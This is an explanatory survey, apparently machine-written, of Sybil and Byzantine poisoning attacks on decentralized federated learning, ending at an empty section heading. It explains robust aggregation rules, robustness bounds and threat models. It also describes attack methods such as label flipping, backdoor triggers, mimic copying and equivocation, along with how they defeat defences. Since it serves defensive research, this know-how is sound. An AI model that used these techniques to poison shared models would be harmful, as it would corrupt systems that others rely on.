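# Sybil attacks on decentralized federated learning: threat models and robustness bounds

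## Decentralized learning, Sybil attacks and what a robustness bound says

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that many parties hold and do not want to share. Each party trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends only the trained copy to a central server, which averages the copies. Decentralized federated learning, or decentralized learning for short, has no central server. The participants form a peer-to-peer network, and each averages its model with those of the few participants it is connected to.

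An open network of this kind has no way to distinguish ten people from one person with ten accounts. In a Sybil attack, one attacker joins under many fake identities, called Sybils, and uses them to steer the shared model. Researchers have responded mostly with robust aggregation rules, which replace the average and limit the effect of a minority of bad inputs, and with theorems about how much bad input such a rule can tolerate. Those theorems hold only under assumptions about the attacker, which a Sybil attacker tries to violate.

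### The training round

Werthenbach and Pouwelse (2023), in *Towards Sybil Resilience in Decentralized Learning*, set the two kinds of training side by side. With a server, every node downloads the current global model, trains it on private data for a fixed number of passes and uploads the result. The server then computes the next global model. The standard formula, FedAvg, weights each node's model by the amount of data behind it:

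$$w^{t+1} = \sum_{i \in N} \frac{|D_i|}{|D|}\, w_i^t$$

Here $w_i^t$ is node $i$'s model in round $t$, $|D_i|$ is the size of its dataset, and $|D|$ is the total size of all the datasets.

Without a server, each node trains its current model on its own data, sends the result to its neighbours, receives theirs, and aggregates their models with its own to produce the model it will train in the next round. There is no global model. Each node holds its own, and these models drift apart during training and move closer together when the nodes average them.

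Decentralized learning scales better than learning through a central server because no machine has to download, store and compare every model in the network. No single failure can halt the training either. But each node can compare only the models its neighbours send, while a server can compare them all. If a node accepts a bad value, it passes that value on in the next round.

### The graph and gossip averaging

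The network is a graph: a set of nodes and a set of undirected edges, each joining two nodes that exchange models. Two nodes with an edge between them are neighbours, and a node's degree is the number of neighbours it has. Gaucher, Dieuleveut and Hendrikx (2025), in *Unified Breakdown Analysis for Byzantine Robust Gossip*, write the usual averaging step, known as gossip, like this:

$$x_i^{t+1} = x_i^t - \eta \sum_{j} w_{ij}\,(x_i^t - x_j^t)$$

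The sum runs over the neighbours $j$ of node $i$, $w_{ij}$ is the weight of the edge between them, and $\eta$ is a step size. Each node moves its model some way towards its neighbours' models. For example, if all weights are 1 and $\eta = 1/3$, a node that holds the value 2 and has two neighbours holding 4 and 6 moves to $2 + (2 + 4)/3 = 4$, the unweighted average of the three values. In general, a node with $d$ neighbours moves to the unweighted average of its own value and theirs when all weights are 1 and $\eta = 1/(d + 1)$.

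If every node is honest and the step size $\eta$ is small enough, repeated gossip brings all nodes to the average of their starting values. Each step multiplies the bound on their squared disagreement by $1 - \eta\mu_2$, where $\mu_2$ is the graph's algebraic connectivity. This is low when the graph is easy to cut in two, so nodes agree slowly in a network of two clusters joined by only a few edges.

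The running example is the network from Werthenbach and Pouwelse's experiments. It has 99 honest nodes, each with at most 8 neighbours. They placed points at random, joined nearby ones, and randomly deleted edges to enforce the limit of 8 while keeping the network connected. They also divided the training data very unevenly, so a node may have many examples of some classes and hardly any of others. This unevenness greatly affects how much robustness anyone can guarantee.

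### One bad input among five numbers

A model is a long list of numbers, but this example uses only one. Suppose a node with four neighbours averages its own value with theirs, and the five values are 10, 11, 12, 12 and 15. The average is 12. If one of the neighbours that held 12 is a Byzantine node, meaning a node that may deviate from the protocol in any way, and it sends 100 instead, the average rises to 29.6.

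The attacker could have forced the average to any other value $U$ by sending $5U - 48$, since the four honest values add up to 48. More generally, *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017) proves that a single Byzantine input can force a weighted sum to any value, whatever fixed non-zero weights the inputs have.

The median of 10, 11, 12, 15 and 100 is 12, and it would still be 12 if the attacker sent a million instead of 100. The trimmed mean drops a fixed share of the inputs at each end and averages the rest. Dropping one at each end leaves 11, 12 and 15, which average about 12.7. Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, define both rules coordinate by coordinate, taking the median or trimmed mean of each model parameter across all inputs, so the output may be a model that no participant sent.

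Blanchard and colleagues proposed Krum, a rule that always outputs one of the models it receives. The user has to state in advance how many bad inputs, $f$, the rule should withstand among $n$. Krum scores each input by summing its squared distances to the $n-f-2$ inputs nearest to it, then outputs the input with the lowest score. Suppose the inputs are 10, 11, 12, 15 and 100, and $f = 1$, so each score uses two neighbours. The value 11 scores $1 + 1 = 2$, while 10 and 12 each score 5, 15 scores 25, and 100 scores 14,969, so Krum outputs 11.

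Krum counts only the nearest inputs because two colluding attackers can defeat a simpler rule, which chooses the input with the smallest total squared distance to all the others. Blanchard and colleagues show how. Suppose the honest values are 10, 11 and 12, and the attackers send 100 and 367. The 367 raises the average of all five values to exactly 100, which is the other attacker's value. The simpler rule therefore picks 100, whose total is 95,054, over the best honest value, 12, whose total is 133,774. Krum ignores the distance to 367 and still picks 11.

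These aggregation rules work while few of the inputs are bad. The table shows what happens as 100 replaces more of the five honest values. Throughout, the trimmed mean drops the highest and lowest values, and Krum is set for one bad input.

| Inputs | Average | Median | Trimmed mean | Krum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 11, 12, 12, 15 | 12 | 12 | 11.7 | 12 |
| 10, 11, 12, 15, 100 | 29.6 | 12 | 12.7 | 11 |
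| 10, 11, 12, 100, 100 | 46.6 | 12 | 41 | 11 |
| 10, 11, 100, 100, 100 | 64.2 | 100 | 70.3 | 100 |

The trimmed mean fails with two bad inputs because it drops only one value at each end. Dropping two at each end would fix this, but with five inputs that leaves only the median. Krum's correct answer in the same row is luck, because its guarantee requires $n > 2f + 2$. Five inputs is the minimum for one attacker, and two attackers would require at least seven. If Krum were reset for two attackers anyway, it would score each input by its single nearest neighbour and select 100, because the two copies of 100 are at distance zero from each other. With three bad inputs out of five, every rule in the table fails.

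### What the attacker is after

An attacker who sends 100 where honest nodes send 12 is doing *untargeted* poisoning, which aims to make the model worse without causing any particular mistake. *Targeted* poisoning aims to cause a specific wrong answer. It has two main forms, and an attacker can carry out either by altering training data and then training normally.

In label flipping, the attacker swaps the labels of two classes in its own data so that its model learns to confuse them. *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (Jimenez-Gutierrez, Falkouskaya and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a driving system that mistakes stop signs for speed limits. In a backdoor attack, the attacker adds a pattern to its training images, such as a small square in the top left corner, and labels all of them with one chosen class. The trained model then behaves normally except on images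 with the square. The usual measure of both attacks is the attack success rate, the share of targeted test inputs for which honest nodes' models give the attacker's chosen answer.

An attacker can also tamper with the model's parameters directly instead of altering the training data. Jimenez-Gutierrez and colleagues call this model poisoning and report that it often does more damage than data poisoning.

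Honest training counteracts label flipping, since any honest node with correctly labelled stop signs trains the model back toward the right label. Werthenbach and Pouwelse found that flipping succeeded more often as they distributed the data less evenly across nodes, probably because fewer nodes then held the targeted classes. They found no clear trend for backdoors. No honest node has pictures with the attacker's square in the corner, so nothing in honest training contradicts the backdoor.

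Most of the theorems also fail to rule out backdoors. They bound the model's error on honest data, which do not contain the trigger, so a model's error can be well below the bound even when the model has a working backdoor. Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*, acknowledge this limitation in their own results, which concern only overall accuracy.

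### What Sybils add

Sybils increase the number of Byzantine nodes, but each can send only what a lone poisoner could, since a Byzantine node can already send anything. Krum and the trimmed mean require the number of bad inputs to be set in advance, and the theorems take that number as given. The computer scientist John Douceur pointed out in 2002 that without an authority to check identities, one party can present as many as it likes. The attacker can then decide how large $f$ is, and can choose the case in the last row of the table.

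Tertulino, Almeida and Alencar (2026), in *Trustworthy Blockchain-based Federated Learning for Electronic Health Records*, measured the share of Sybils at which robust aggregation fails. They trained a model to predict deaths in hospital, with real patient records divided among ten simulated hospitals and a server doing the aggregation. Krum, the median and the trimmed mean all held against a minority of Sybils, but all failed once half the participants were Sybils that had trained on real records with the labels flipped. An attacker may need far fewer Sybils against a plain average. In an experiment by Fung and colleagues, who built the similarity-based defence FoolsGold, two Sybils made the final model classify 96.2% of handwritten 1s as 7s (cited by Jimenez-Gutierrez and colleagues).

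In decentralized learning, Sybils have no effect until they connect to honest nodes, so the relevant unit is the *attack edge*, a connection between a Sybil and an honest node. The attack edge density $\varphi$ is the average number of attack edges per honest node. At $\varphi = 1$ the example network has 99 attack edges, and since Werthenbach and Pouwelse spread them as evenly as possible, every honest node has exactly one Sybil neighbour. Counting the node's own model, that is one bad input in nine if the node has eight neighbours in all, and one in three if it has two.

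At $\varphi = 4$, a node with eight neighbours still has a bare honest majority, four honest neighbours plus itself against four Sybils. A node with six neighbours has lost its majority, four to three. Werthenbach and Pouwelse tested both densities on a set of clothing images. At $\varphi = 1$ several rules stopped label flipping, and at $\varphi = 4$ most of them gave way. (FoolsGold and the authors' own SybilWall, which both look for Sybils that resemble each other, did not.)

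### The breakdown point and the error floor

A robustness bound has a breakdown point and an error floor. The breakdown point is the amount of malicious participation beyond which the guarantee no longer holds. The error floor is the error that remains, however long training runs, even when malicious participation is below that point. A claim that a defence "tolerates 30% attackers" gives only the breakdown point, so the model could still be too inaccurate to be useful, no matter how long it trains.

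Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Distributed Learning*, proved both halves in one theorem, for learning through a server. They first need a way to say how much honest nodes differ. Each node's data define a gradient, the direction in which changing the model raises that node's loss fastest. The condition is that the honest gradients, on average, lie within a squared distance of $G^2 + B^2\|\nabla L\|^2$ from their mean $\nabla L$. Roughly, $G$ measures the disagreement that is still there at the best common model, and $B$ the disagreement that grows with the distance from it. With $f$ Byzantine nodes out of $n$, an algorithm can guarantee an error $\varepsilon$ only if

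$$\frac{f}{n} < \frac{1}{2+B^2} \quad\text{and}\quad \varepsilon \ge \frac{A\,G^2}{8\mu}$$

where $\mu$ describes how sharply the loss curves around its minimum, and $A$ stands for $f/(n-2f-B^2f)$. The inequality on the left is the breakdown point. If $B = 0$ it is the familiar one half, and as $B$ grows it falls. The expression on the right is the floor. Its factor $A$ shows how the floor rises with the number of attackers, here for nine inputs, as at a node with eight neighbours:

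| Bad inputs out of 9 | Factor if $B^2 = 0$ | Factor if $B^2 = 1$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 1 | no guarantee |
| 4 | 4 | no guarantee |

So even where four attackers are formally below the breakdown point, the unavoidable error is 28 times as large as with one attacker. A node in a graph is not a server, and the numbers only illustrate the shape of the curve. The lower breakdown point also shows up in practice. Allouah and colleagues trained a classifier of handwritten digits with ten honest nodes, each holding images of only one digit, and added between one and nine attackers. Krum, the median, the trimmed mean and a fourth rule all stopped converging once attackers made up more than a quarter of the nodes.

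Karimireddy and colleagues attribute the error floor to the server's inability to tell whether an unusual update comes from an attacker or from an honest node with unusual data. The server should ignore the update in the first case, but in the second it contains information the other nodes lack. The proof by Allouah and colleagues uses the same ambiguity. In it, $f$ nodes favor one model, another $f$ favor a different model, and the remaining nodes have only a weak preference. Either group of $f$ could be lying. The algorithm receives identical inputs in both cases, so it must give the same answer, which is wrong in at least one of them. More training does not help because it provides no evidence about which group is lying.

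The five numbers show the same thing from the attacker's side. Honest nodes hold 10, 11, 12 and 15, which average 12, and the attacker copies the node that holds 10 instead of sending 100. No filter can single out the copied value as malicious, because an honest node sent the same value. The median is now 11, the trimmed mean is 11, and Krum outputs 10. The plain average is 11.6, the closest to the honest average. If all four honest nodes had held 12, one attacker could not have changed the median or Krum's output.

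Karimireddy and colleagues tested this copying attack, called *mimic*, with 25 nodes, 5 of them attackers. The nodes trained on handwritten digits, sorted so that honest nodes held different ones. Plain averaging reached 92.7% accuracy, the median 64.3% and Krum 37.3%. When all nodes drew their data from the same distribution, every rule stayed above 90%. They also found that robust rules can fail on uneven data with no attacker present. On a dataset where some digits were rare, averaging reached 98.8% and the median 80.4%, because the median ignored the nodes that held the rare digits. A rule that discards outliers also discards unusual honest nodes, which can lower accuracy in every round, even without an attack.

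Gradient noise and finite datasets also add to the error floor. Nodes usually compute gradients on small random batches of data, and the resulting noise makes an attacker's updates harder to distinguish from honest ones. Ruan, Wang and Liu (2026), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed SGD*, proved that this part of the floor disappears if each node sends a running average of its recent gradients (momentum), but the part due to differences between nodes' data remains. Finite datasets contribute even when all honest nodes sample from the same distribution. With $k$ examples per node, $m$ nodes and a share $\alpha$ of attackers, Yin and colleagues showed that no algorithm can do better than an error of order $\alpha/\sqrt{k} + 1/\sqrt{km}$ on strongly convex problems. Adding nodes shrinks only the second term.

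How close a rule comes to the floor depends on its robustness coefficient $\kappa$. The squared distance between the rule's output and the honest average is at most $\kappa$ times the spread of the honest inputs. Ruan and colleagues note that no rule can have a $\kappa$ below $f/(n-2f)$, which is one third for one attacker among five. *Fixing by Mixing* (2023) proves a $\kappa$ of $6(1 + f/(n-2f))$, or 8 in the same case, for a slightly modified Krum that works when attackers control up to half the inputs. Part of the gap between 8 and one third may be due to loose proofs. *Byzantine Machine Learning* (Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues, 2026) has since tightened the bounds for Krum and given the first proof that MultiKrum, a popular variant that averages several low-scoring inputs, is robust.

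The floor can also vanish if one model fits every honest node's data perfectly, as a large enough neural network may, because then $G = 0$. The honest gradients all shrink near that model, so an attacker who keeps sending large ones stands out. Karimireddy and colleagues proved convergence to the optimum in this case, provided that $B$ and the share of attackers are small enough. They consider the assumption of a perfect fit realistic for large models, but it concerns honest nodes' data, which nobody gets to inspect in decentralized learning.

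Without a server the bound keeps its two halves, but the breakdown point changes. Gaucher and colleagues show that when every node is connected to every other, it falls from one half to one third. On sparser graphs a share of all nodes is no longer the right measure, and they use the Byzantine weight $b(i)$, the total weight that honest node $i$ gives to its malicious neighbours. For training with several gossip steps between gradient computations, their bound on the average squared gradient after $T$ rounds is of order

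$$\frac{1}{1-\delta}\left(L\sigma\sqrt{\frac{\delta}{\gamma T}} + \frac{\delta}{\gamma}\,\zeta^2\right)$$

The first term in the brackets, which contains the gradient noise $\sigma$ and the smoothness constant $L$ of the loss, goes to zero as training continues. The second term does not depend on $T$, and multiplying it by the fraction in front of the brackets gives the floor, which grows with $\zeta^2$, the disagreement between honest nodes' gradients. The quantity $\delta$ compares the largest Byzantine weight with the algebraic connectivity of the honest subgraph (the network without the Sybils and their edges), and the guarantee ends when $\delta$ reaches 1. The factor $\gamma$ is smaller for poorly connected graphs, which raises the floor further. In the example network at $\varphi = 1$, with unit weights, $b(i)$ is 1 at every honest node. Whether $\delta$ stays below 1 then depends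 on how the 99 honest nodes are connected to each other.

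## Writing down what the attacker can do

Every bound in the previous section depends on a number that describes the attacker, such as $f/n$ or $b(i)$. That number comes from the threat model, the written statement of what the attacker can do. Papers on decentralized learning use four kinds of number. A count is the number of Byzantine nodes, and a global fraction is that count divided by the total number of nodes. A local weight is the Byzantine weight $b(i)$ at a single honest node. A sampled fraction, used when honest nodes pick new partners at random every round, is the largest share of attackers that any honest node is likely to have among its inputs.

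A small global fraction does not imply small local weights. In *Model-Consistent Byzantine-Resilient Decentralized Federated Learning for Collaborative Missions*, Li, Bhujel and colleagues (2026) point out that an attacker may control most of a victim's neighbours but only a small part of the network. In the example network, if seven of an honest node's eight neighbours are Sybils, they make up 6.6% of all nodes but supply seven of that node's nine inputs.

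### Seven questions

Anyone writing a threat model can answer these questions in order. At least one answer must include the kind of number the bound uses.

1. What does the attacker want? The answer fixes the error that the bound has to limit, such as lost accuracy or the success rate of a backdoor. The exact criterion matters a great deal. Gaucher and colleagues ask only that averaging bring the honest models closer, on average, to their initial mean. If the models instead had to converge to one point inside the convex hull of their starting values, gossip would need at least $(d+2)f+1$ nodes for a model with $d$ parameters. For one attacker and a million parameters, that is more than a million nodes.
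2. How many identities can the attacker have? A limit supplies a count or a global fraction. *OpenCLAW-Nexus* (2026) contrasts closed membership, where the set of voters is fixed and $f < n/3$ guarantees safety, with open admission, where the attacker creates identities freely. In a permissionless network the answer is "any number", so the limit has to come from one of the next three questions.
3. How much computing power does it have? This supplies a count if every identity has to do some work. Mosqueda González, Hasan and Brunie, in *Mitigation of Sybil-based Poisoning Attacks in Permissionless Decentralized Learning*, let the attacker create unlimited Sybils but solve only $P$ computational puzzles per round, and a new Sybil must solve one to take part. *Secure Distributed Training at Scale* (2021) measures the attackers by their share $\delta$ of all computing power, as if they ran $\lfloor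 \delta n \rfloor$ of $n$ identical computers. That is a global fraction.
4. How many connections to honest nodes can it get? A maximum per node supplies the local weight. An average does not. The example network's 99 attack edges at $\varphi = 1$ could just as well be seven at each of 14 nodes and one somewhere else.
5. Can it choose its position? If so, the bound has to use the worst-placed honest node. If chance decides, a probability can replace the worst case. In *FedSharp* (2026), at most $b$ Byzantine nodes land uniformly at random on a ring, where each node receives models from its $S$ predecessors. El Mrini, Farhadkhani and Guerraoui (2025), in *Robust and Efficient Collaborative Learning*, have every honest node draw $s$ others at random in each round. This yields the sampled fraction $\hat{b}/(s+1)$, where $\hat{b}$ is a number of attackers that, with high probability, no honest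 node's draw ever exceeds.
6. What does it know? This answer supplies no number, but it determines which attacks the bound has to cover.
7. What can it send, and to whom? This changes the breakdown point itself, because a network can tolerate more attackers if each of them must send everyone the same message.

Experimenters often leave the fifth question unanswered. *Optimizing Byzantine Node Placement in Decentralized Federated Learning* (Gabrielli and Tolomei, 2026) reviewed how earlier papers placed their attackers and found no common convention. Some chose positions at random, some chose them ad hoc, and one used the last $m$ nodes in the numbering.

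### What the attacker knows

The least informed attacker carries out what *PoCQ* (2026) calls a blind attack, changing its own update without considering anyone else's. Sybils that only train on altered data do this. The best informed attacker is omniscient. In El Mrini and colleagues' model, it knows the honest nodes' updates, which partners each of them draws, and how they aggregate. In their experiments, the attackers use the honest models a node has received in that round to compute their own to suit the aggregation rule. The attacker in *Collaborative Learning in the Jungle (Decentralized, Byzantine, Heterogeneous, Asynchronous and Nonconvex Learning)* (2020) also knows the dataset and can delay messages, while no honest node knows which others are honest.

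Sybils get much of an omniscient attacker's knowledge just by connecting to honest nodes. At $\varphi = 1$ every honest node in the example network has a Sybil neighbour, so the attacker receives all 99 honest models in every round, though not the private data. If it can wait for these models before sending its own, it has all it needs for the copying attack in the previous section.

Gabrielli and Tolomei assume that the attacker knows the whole network graph, since otherwise a defence might be relying on secrecy. Overestimating the attacker's knowledge is safe in a theorem, because a bound that holds against an omniscient attacker also holds against a less informed one. Success in an experiment against a less informed attacker doesn't guarantee success against a better informed one, so a defence that stops blind label flipping may still fail against an attacker that looks at the honest models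 first.

### Seven assumptions and what supports them

Werthenbach and Pouwelse believe that their SybilWall was the first defence against Sybil poisoning in decentralized learning. Their threat model has seven assumptions:

1. The attacker communicates with other nodes only through the standard software interface. It cannot alter their models or data, but it can do what it likes with its own model. The interface makes each node send the same model to all its neighbours, and signatures prevent nodes from impersonating each other.
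2. The cryptography is secure.
3. The attacker can create any number of Sybils and connect them to any honest nodes it chooses.
4. The Sybils' models are very similar to each other, compared with honest models.
5. Creating Sybils does not increase the attacker's computing power.
6. No node has more than a fixed number of neighbours.
7. Every node has at least one honest neighbour.

A protocol can enforce only some of these assumptions. If the cryptography is secure, honest software can ignore messages with invalid signatures and prevent other nodes from changing its model or data. An honest node can also refuse a ninth neighbour. The third assumption needs no enforcement because it only grants the attacker a power.

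Other parts need an outside mechanism, because a node cannot see how many neighbours a Sybil has or what the Sybil sent to them. Werthenbach and Pouwelse suggest finding a node's other connections by measuring network latency, or by random walks, which tend to lead to well-connected nodes. To check what a Sybil sent to others, they suggest an accounting system called ConTrib. *Sustainable Cooperation in Peer-To-Peer Networks* (2023) explains that the two parties to an exchange record it in personal ledgers and the receiver confirms the record. ConTrib documents abuse, so neighbours could presumably compare records to catch a Sybil that sent them different versions of a model, but only after those versions had arrived.

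They suggest an invite-only network to provide the honest neighbour. This is odd, because elsewhere in the paper they object that invite-only systems are slow to gain users. Invitations would also restrict the number of Sybils, which the third assumption leaves unlimited.

The remaining two conditions, similarity and limited computing power, are only assumptions about the attacker. An attacker that lacks the computing power to train a separate model for each Sybil has to send similar ones. Werthenbach and Pouwelse themselves point out that both assumptions can fail, because a click farm has plenty of computing power and an attacker could make its Sybils look different by adding random noise to parameters that hardly affect the model. Their experiments impose two more restrictions that are not on the list: the attackers poison only their training data, and no node, Sybil or honest, joins or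 leaves during training.

### Six threat models compared

The table applies the questions to six papers. "Equivocation" means sending different models to different neighbours.

| Threat model | Identities | Computing power | Position | Knowledge | Equivocation | Number for the bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Werthenbach and Pouwelse | unlimited | too little to train each Sybil separately | attacker's choice, with a cap on degree | unspecified | forbidden | attack edge density $\varphi$ |
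| Gaucher and colleagues | no limit except the local weight | no limit | any, within the local weight | everything | allowed | local weight $b(i)$ |
| Mosqueda González and colleagues | unlimited | $P$ puzzles per round | no graph | unspecified | one update per key and round | count |
| El Mrini and colleagues | fewer than half of all nodes | no limit | random draw every round | everything | allowed | sampled fraction |
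| Tertulino and colleagues | unlimited, but only those with a credential get in | no limit | no graph | current global model | irrelevant, as there is one aggregator | global fraction |
| Gabrielli and Tolomei | $m$ captured participants | no limit | attacker's choice | the whole graph | none | count |

The two threat models without a graph do not carry over directly to gossip networks. In one, all updates go to a single aggregator that Tertulino and colleagues assume to be honest. In the other, they go to a group of verifiers that agree on one global model. Both models apply one rule to all the inputs at once, so the number or global fraction of Sybils is enough to describe the attacker. In a gossip network, the same number of Sybils could make up all of one node's neighbors.

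In Gabrielli and Tolomei's model, the attacker captures existing participants. Each captured node keeps its connections and leaves the network with one fewer honest node, whereas a Sybil is an added node that has to obtain its connections. Gabrielli and Tolomei also assume that honest nodes use plain averaging, which restricts the defender, although they test robust rules separately.

In the entry for Werthenbach and Pouwelse, $\varphi$ describes only their experiments, because they prove no bound.

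### Equivocation and signed messages

Suppose one honest node holds 10 and another holds 14, and both have the same malicious neighbour. The malicious node sends 8 to the first and 16 to the second. Neither value looks extreme, and the two average 12, just as the honest values do. But they push the honest nodes apart when gossip should be bringing them together. Gaucher and colleagues built an attack on this principle. It finds a place where the graph is easy to cut and pushes the two sides in opposite directions. In a test on handwritten digits, it disrupted three of four robust aggregation rules more than older attacks did.

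Signatures alone do not prevent equivocation, because the attacker can sign both models. But if the recipients compare what they received, two different models signed with the same key for the same round prove that the sender equivocated. *Secure Distributed Training at Scale* uses signed broadcasts, and requires peers to know each other's public keys and the network to deliver every broadcast to all honest peers despite the Sybils.

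Khan, Naqvi and Vaidya (2019), in *Exact Byzantine Consensus on Undirected Graphs under Local Broadcast Model*, worked out exactly how the requirements on a network relax when equivocation is impossible. The nodes must agree on a single bit, and up to $f$ of them are Byzantine. If attackers can equivocate, the network needs at least $3f+1$ nodes and a connectivity of at least $2f+1$, where connectivity is the number of nodes that must be removed to disconnect the network. If all neighbours of a node hear the same message, a connectivity of $\lfloor 3f/2 \rfloor + 1$ is enough, provided every node has at least $2f$ neighbours. With four attackers, the required connectivity falls from 9 to 7.

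A ring of five nodes shows why overhearing helps. Its connectivity is 2, too low to tolerate even one equivocating attacker. Now suppose that each node overhears everything its neighbours send. Node 1 sends a message to node 4 by two routes, one through nodes 2 and 3 and the other through node 5. If node 3 alters the message, node 2 overhears this and reports it to node 1. Node 1 cannot tell whether node 2 or node 3 is lying, but one of them must be. Since there is only one attacker, node 5 is honest and messages through it are reliable. The exact thresholds apply to agreement on a bit, not to averaging models.

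Nodes on separate internet connections cannot overhear each other, so they have to exchange extra messages. In DFL-C, the system by Li and colleagues, every node sends its update to all the others, and each recipient passes on what it received. An update counts only if $N-F$ of the $N$ nodes report the same version, where $F$ is the maximum number of Byzantine nodes. With ten nodes and three attackers, seven reports must match. Two different versions cannot both get seven reports, because any two groups of seven out of ten share at least four nodes, and at least one of these is honest and reports only one version. The general condition is $N \ge 3F+1$.

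This takes a lot of communication, because every pair of nodes must be able to exchange messages and the number of messages per node grows with the square of $N$. Li and colleagues tested DFL-C with 4 to 13 nodes. Agreement took tens of milliseconds for a small model and seconds to tens of seconds for larger ones. They call this minimal compared with training time, which is true on their Raspberry Pi computers, where a round takes one to four hours, but less clear on their GPU machines, where a training session takes 3 to 10 seconds.

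Preventing equivocation achieves less against Sybils. The condition $N \ge 3F+1$ already requires a limit on the number of identities, and an attacker that cannot send two different models from one identity can send them from two. If each Sybil has only one attack edge, the attacker can send every honest node a model made specially for that node without any Sybil breaking the broadcast rule. In the threat model of Werthenbach and Pouwelse, the assumptions about similarity and computing power are the only obstacles to this attack.

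### Two meanings of "20% attackers"

Gaucher and colleagues state that their method tolerates up to one fifth Byzantine nodes in a fully connected network. El Mrini and colleagues report good results with up to 20% adversarial nodes. The two figures look the same but differ in a network of 30 nodes.

The first figure comes from a theorem about the global fraction of attackers. The theorem requires the honest nodes to outnumber the attackers by more than four to one, so it covers five attackers among 30 nodes but not six. Within that limit, it guarantees that one averaging step brings the honest models closer, on average, to their initial mean, whatever the attackers send.

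The second figure comes from an experiment with six attackers among 30 nodes. Each honest node drew 15 others per round, including about three attackers on average. About one draw in 95 contains all six attackers, and the 24 honest nodes made 4,800 draws over 200 rounds. Some nodes therefore almost certainly aggregated their own model with 15 others, six of them malicious, which is a sampled fraction of 37.5%. The honest nodes' models still classified handwritten digits accurately under the three attacks tested.

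El Mrini and colleagues' convergence condition does not cover this case. It requires the robustness coefficient $\kappa$ to be below one sixth, but with six bad inputs out of 16, no rule can have a $\kappa$ below $6/(16-12) = 1.5$. Their 20% is therefore measured rather than proved. It also depends on network size. With 100 nodes and still 15 draws each, they put the limit at ten attackers, or 10%, because with more than that, attackers may make up half of some honest node's inputs.

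## Unlimited identities and admission by credential

The example network has 99 honest nodes. An attacker who adds $f$ Sybils makes up a fraction $f/(99+f)$ of all nodes, so any limit on that fraction is also a limit on the number of Sybils:

| Limit in the guarantee | Most Sybils it allows | Sybils that break it |
|---|---|---|
| less than one fifth | 24 | 25 |
| less than one quarter | 32 | 33 |
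| less than one third | 49 | 50 |
| less than one half | 98 | 99 |

The attacker needs $\rho/(1-\rho)$ Sybils per honest node to make up a fraction $\rho$ of the nodes, which is one for half and nine for 90%. In a permissionless network, an identity is usually a cryptographic key pair, and a laptop can generate thousands of them in a minute. Recruiting honest participants hardly helps, because the attacker needs only one more Sybil for each new participant to reach half.

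The condition $f < n/2$ means that the attacker has created fewer Sybils than there are honest nodes. The honest nodes cannot check this, because they do not know how many of the $n$ nodes are Sybils.

### One vote per identity

*GISKARD* (Touat, Sabater and colleagues, 2026) gives a recent bound of this form. Its system, Giskard, uses binary search to compute the median of each model parameter over a whole network without revealing anyone's model. In each step, every node reports whether its value is at or below a public threshold. Small committees of nodes add up these reports in secret-shared form and check that each is 0 or 1. If at least $\lfloor n/2 \rfloor + 1$ nodes reported "at or below", the search continues below the threshold, and otherwise above it.

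The check on the answers limits each Byzantine node to changing the count by one. This gives a clean theorem. If $\bar{x}$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the honest values, the output $\hat{M}$ satisfies

$$|\hat{M} - \bar{x}| \le \sqrt{\kappa_0}\,\sigma + \frac{q}{2}, \qquad \kappa_0 = \frac{n-f}{\lceil n/2 \rceil - f}$$

whatever the attackers answer, as long as $f < n/2$. Here $q$ is the precision at which the search stops. With 99 honest nodes, $n-f$ is always 99, and the bound grows as follows:

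| Sybils | Share of all nodes | $\kappa_0$ | Largest error, in honest standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.2% | 2.2 | 1.5 |
| 33 | 25% | 3.0 | 1.7 |
| 50 | 33.6% | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| 90 | 47.6% | 19.8 | 4.4 |
| 98 | 49.7% | 99 | 9.9 |
| 99 | 50% | undefined | no limit |

The last two rows follow from how the search works. Suppose every Sybil always answers "above". With 98 Sybils there are 197 nodes, and the search moves down only when 99 nodes answer "at or below". All 99 honest nodes must therefore agree, so the search ends at the largest honest value. With 99 Sybils, moving down would take 100 such answers, but there are only 99 honest nodes, so the search climbs to the top of the permitted range.

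A better aggregation rule would not help much near the limit, because the lower bound on the robustness coefficient that Ruan and colleagues note, $f/(n-2f)$, is already 98 for 98 Sybils.

The limit of one half applies only to the median. The complete Giskard protocol requires $f < n/4$ because its committees and its secure multiplication both need a larger honest majority. 33 Sybils are therefore enough to break its guarantee. Sybils that hold enough of a committee's secret shares can also violate privacy by reconstructing the answers of honest nodes.

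Even when a quarter of the parties are attackers, the error floor can be high. Touat and colleagues tested their median on handwritten digits with 100 parties, including 25 attackers who knew every honest update. Accuracy was 97% when all parties had similar data, but 18% when about half the parties had at least three quarters of their examples from one class.

Giskard also assumes a fixed set of parties, an attacker who picks which of them to corrupt before the protocol starts, and a public-key infrastructure that authenticates them. It therefore takes the identities of the $n$ parties as given. The theorem is sound under these assumptions, but they exclude an attacker who registers more parties.

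### Why no rule survives a majority unaided

When half of the inputs are fake, it may be impossible to tell which half is honest. *Learning from Untrusted Data* (Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant, 2016) describes a case in which the fake data have the same distribution as the real data, shifted by a large amount. For example, 99 honest nodes might hold values around 12, while 99 Sybils hold the same values plus 88. Allouah and colleagues use the same ambiguity in their proof.

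Charikar and colleagues offer two ways to learn when most inputs may be dishonest. The first is to return a short list of answers, at least one of which is guaranteed to be accurate. If a fraction $\alpha$ of the inputs is honest, the length of the list is polynomial in $1/\alpha$. For example, an attacker with 891 Sybils can split them into nine groups of 99 and make each look as plausible as the honest group, so the list needs at least ten entries. The second is to use verified data to pick an entry from the list, which takes on the order of $\log m$ verified examples for $m$ candidates.

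With verified data, the number of Sybils matters much less. The error bound for estimating a mean is of order $\sigma/\sqrt{\alpha}$, up to logarithmic factors. Going from 99 Sybils to 9,801 lowers $\alpha$ from one half to 1%, which raises this bound about sevenfold but does not remove it. The estimate can still be too inaccurate to be useful. *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation* (2025) points out that the lists from earlier algorithms were inaccurate, so even the best entry was a poor estimate.

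A defence that claims to survive a Sybil majority must therefore rely on more than the inputs. It can use information the attacker does not control, such as trusted data, or assume that the attacker will not send certain inputs.

### Trusted data on a server

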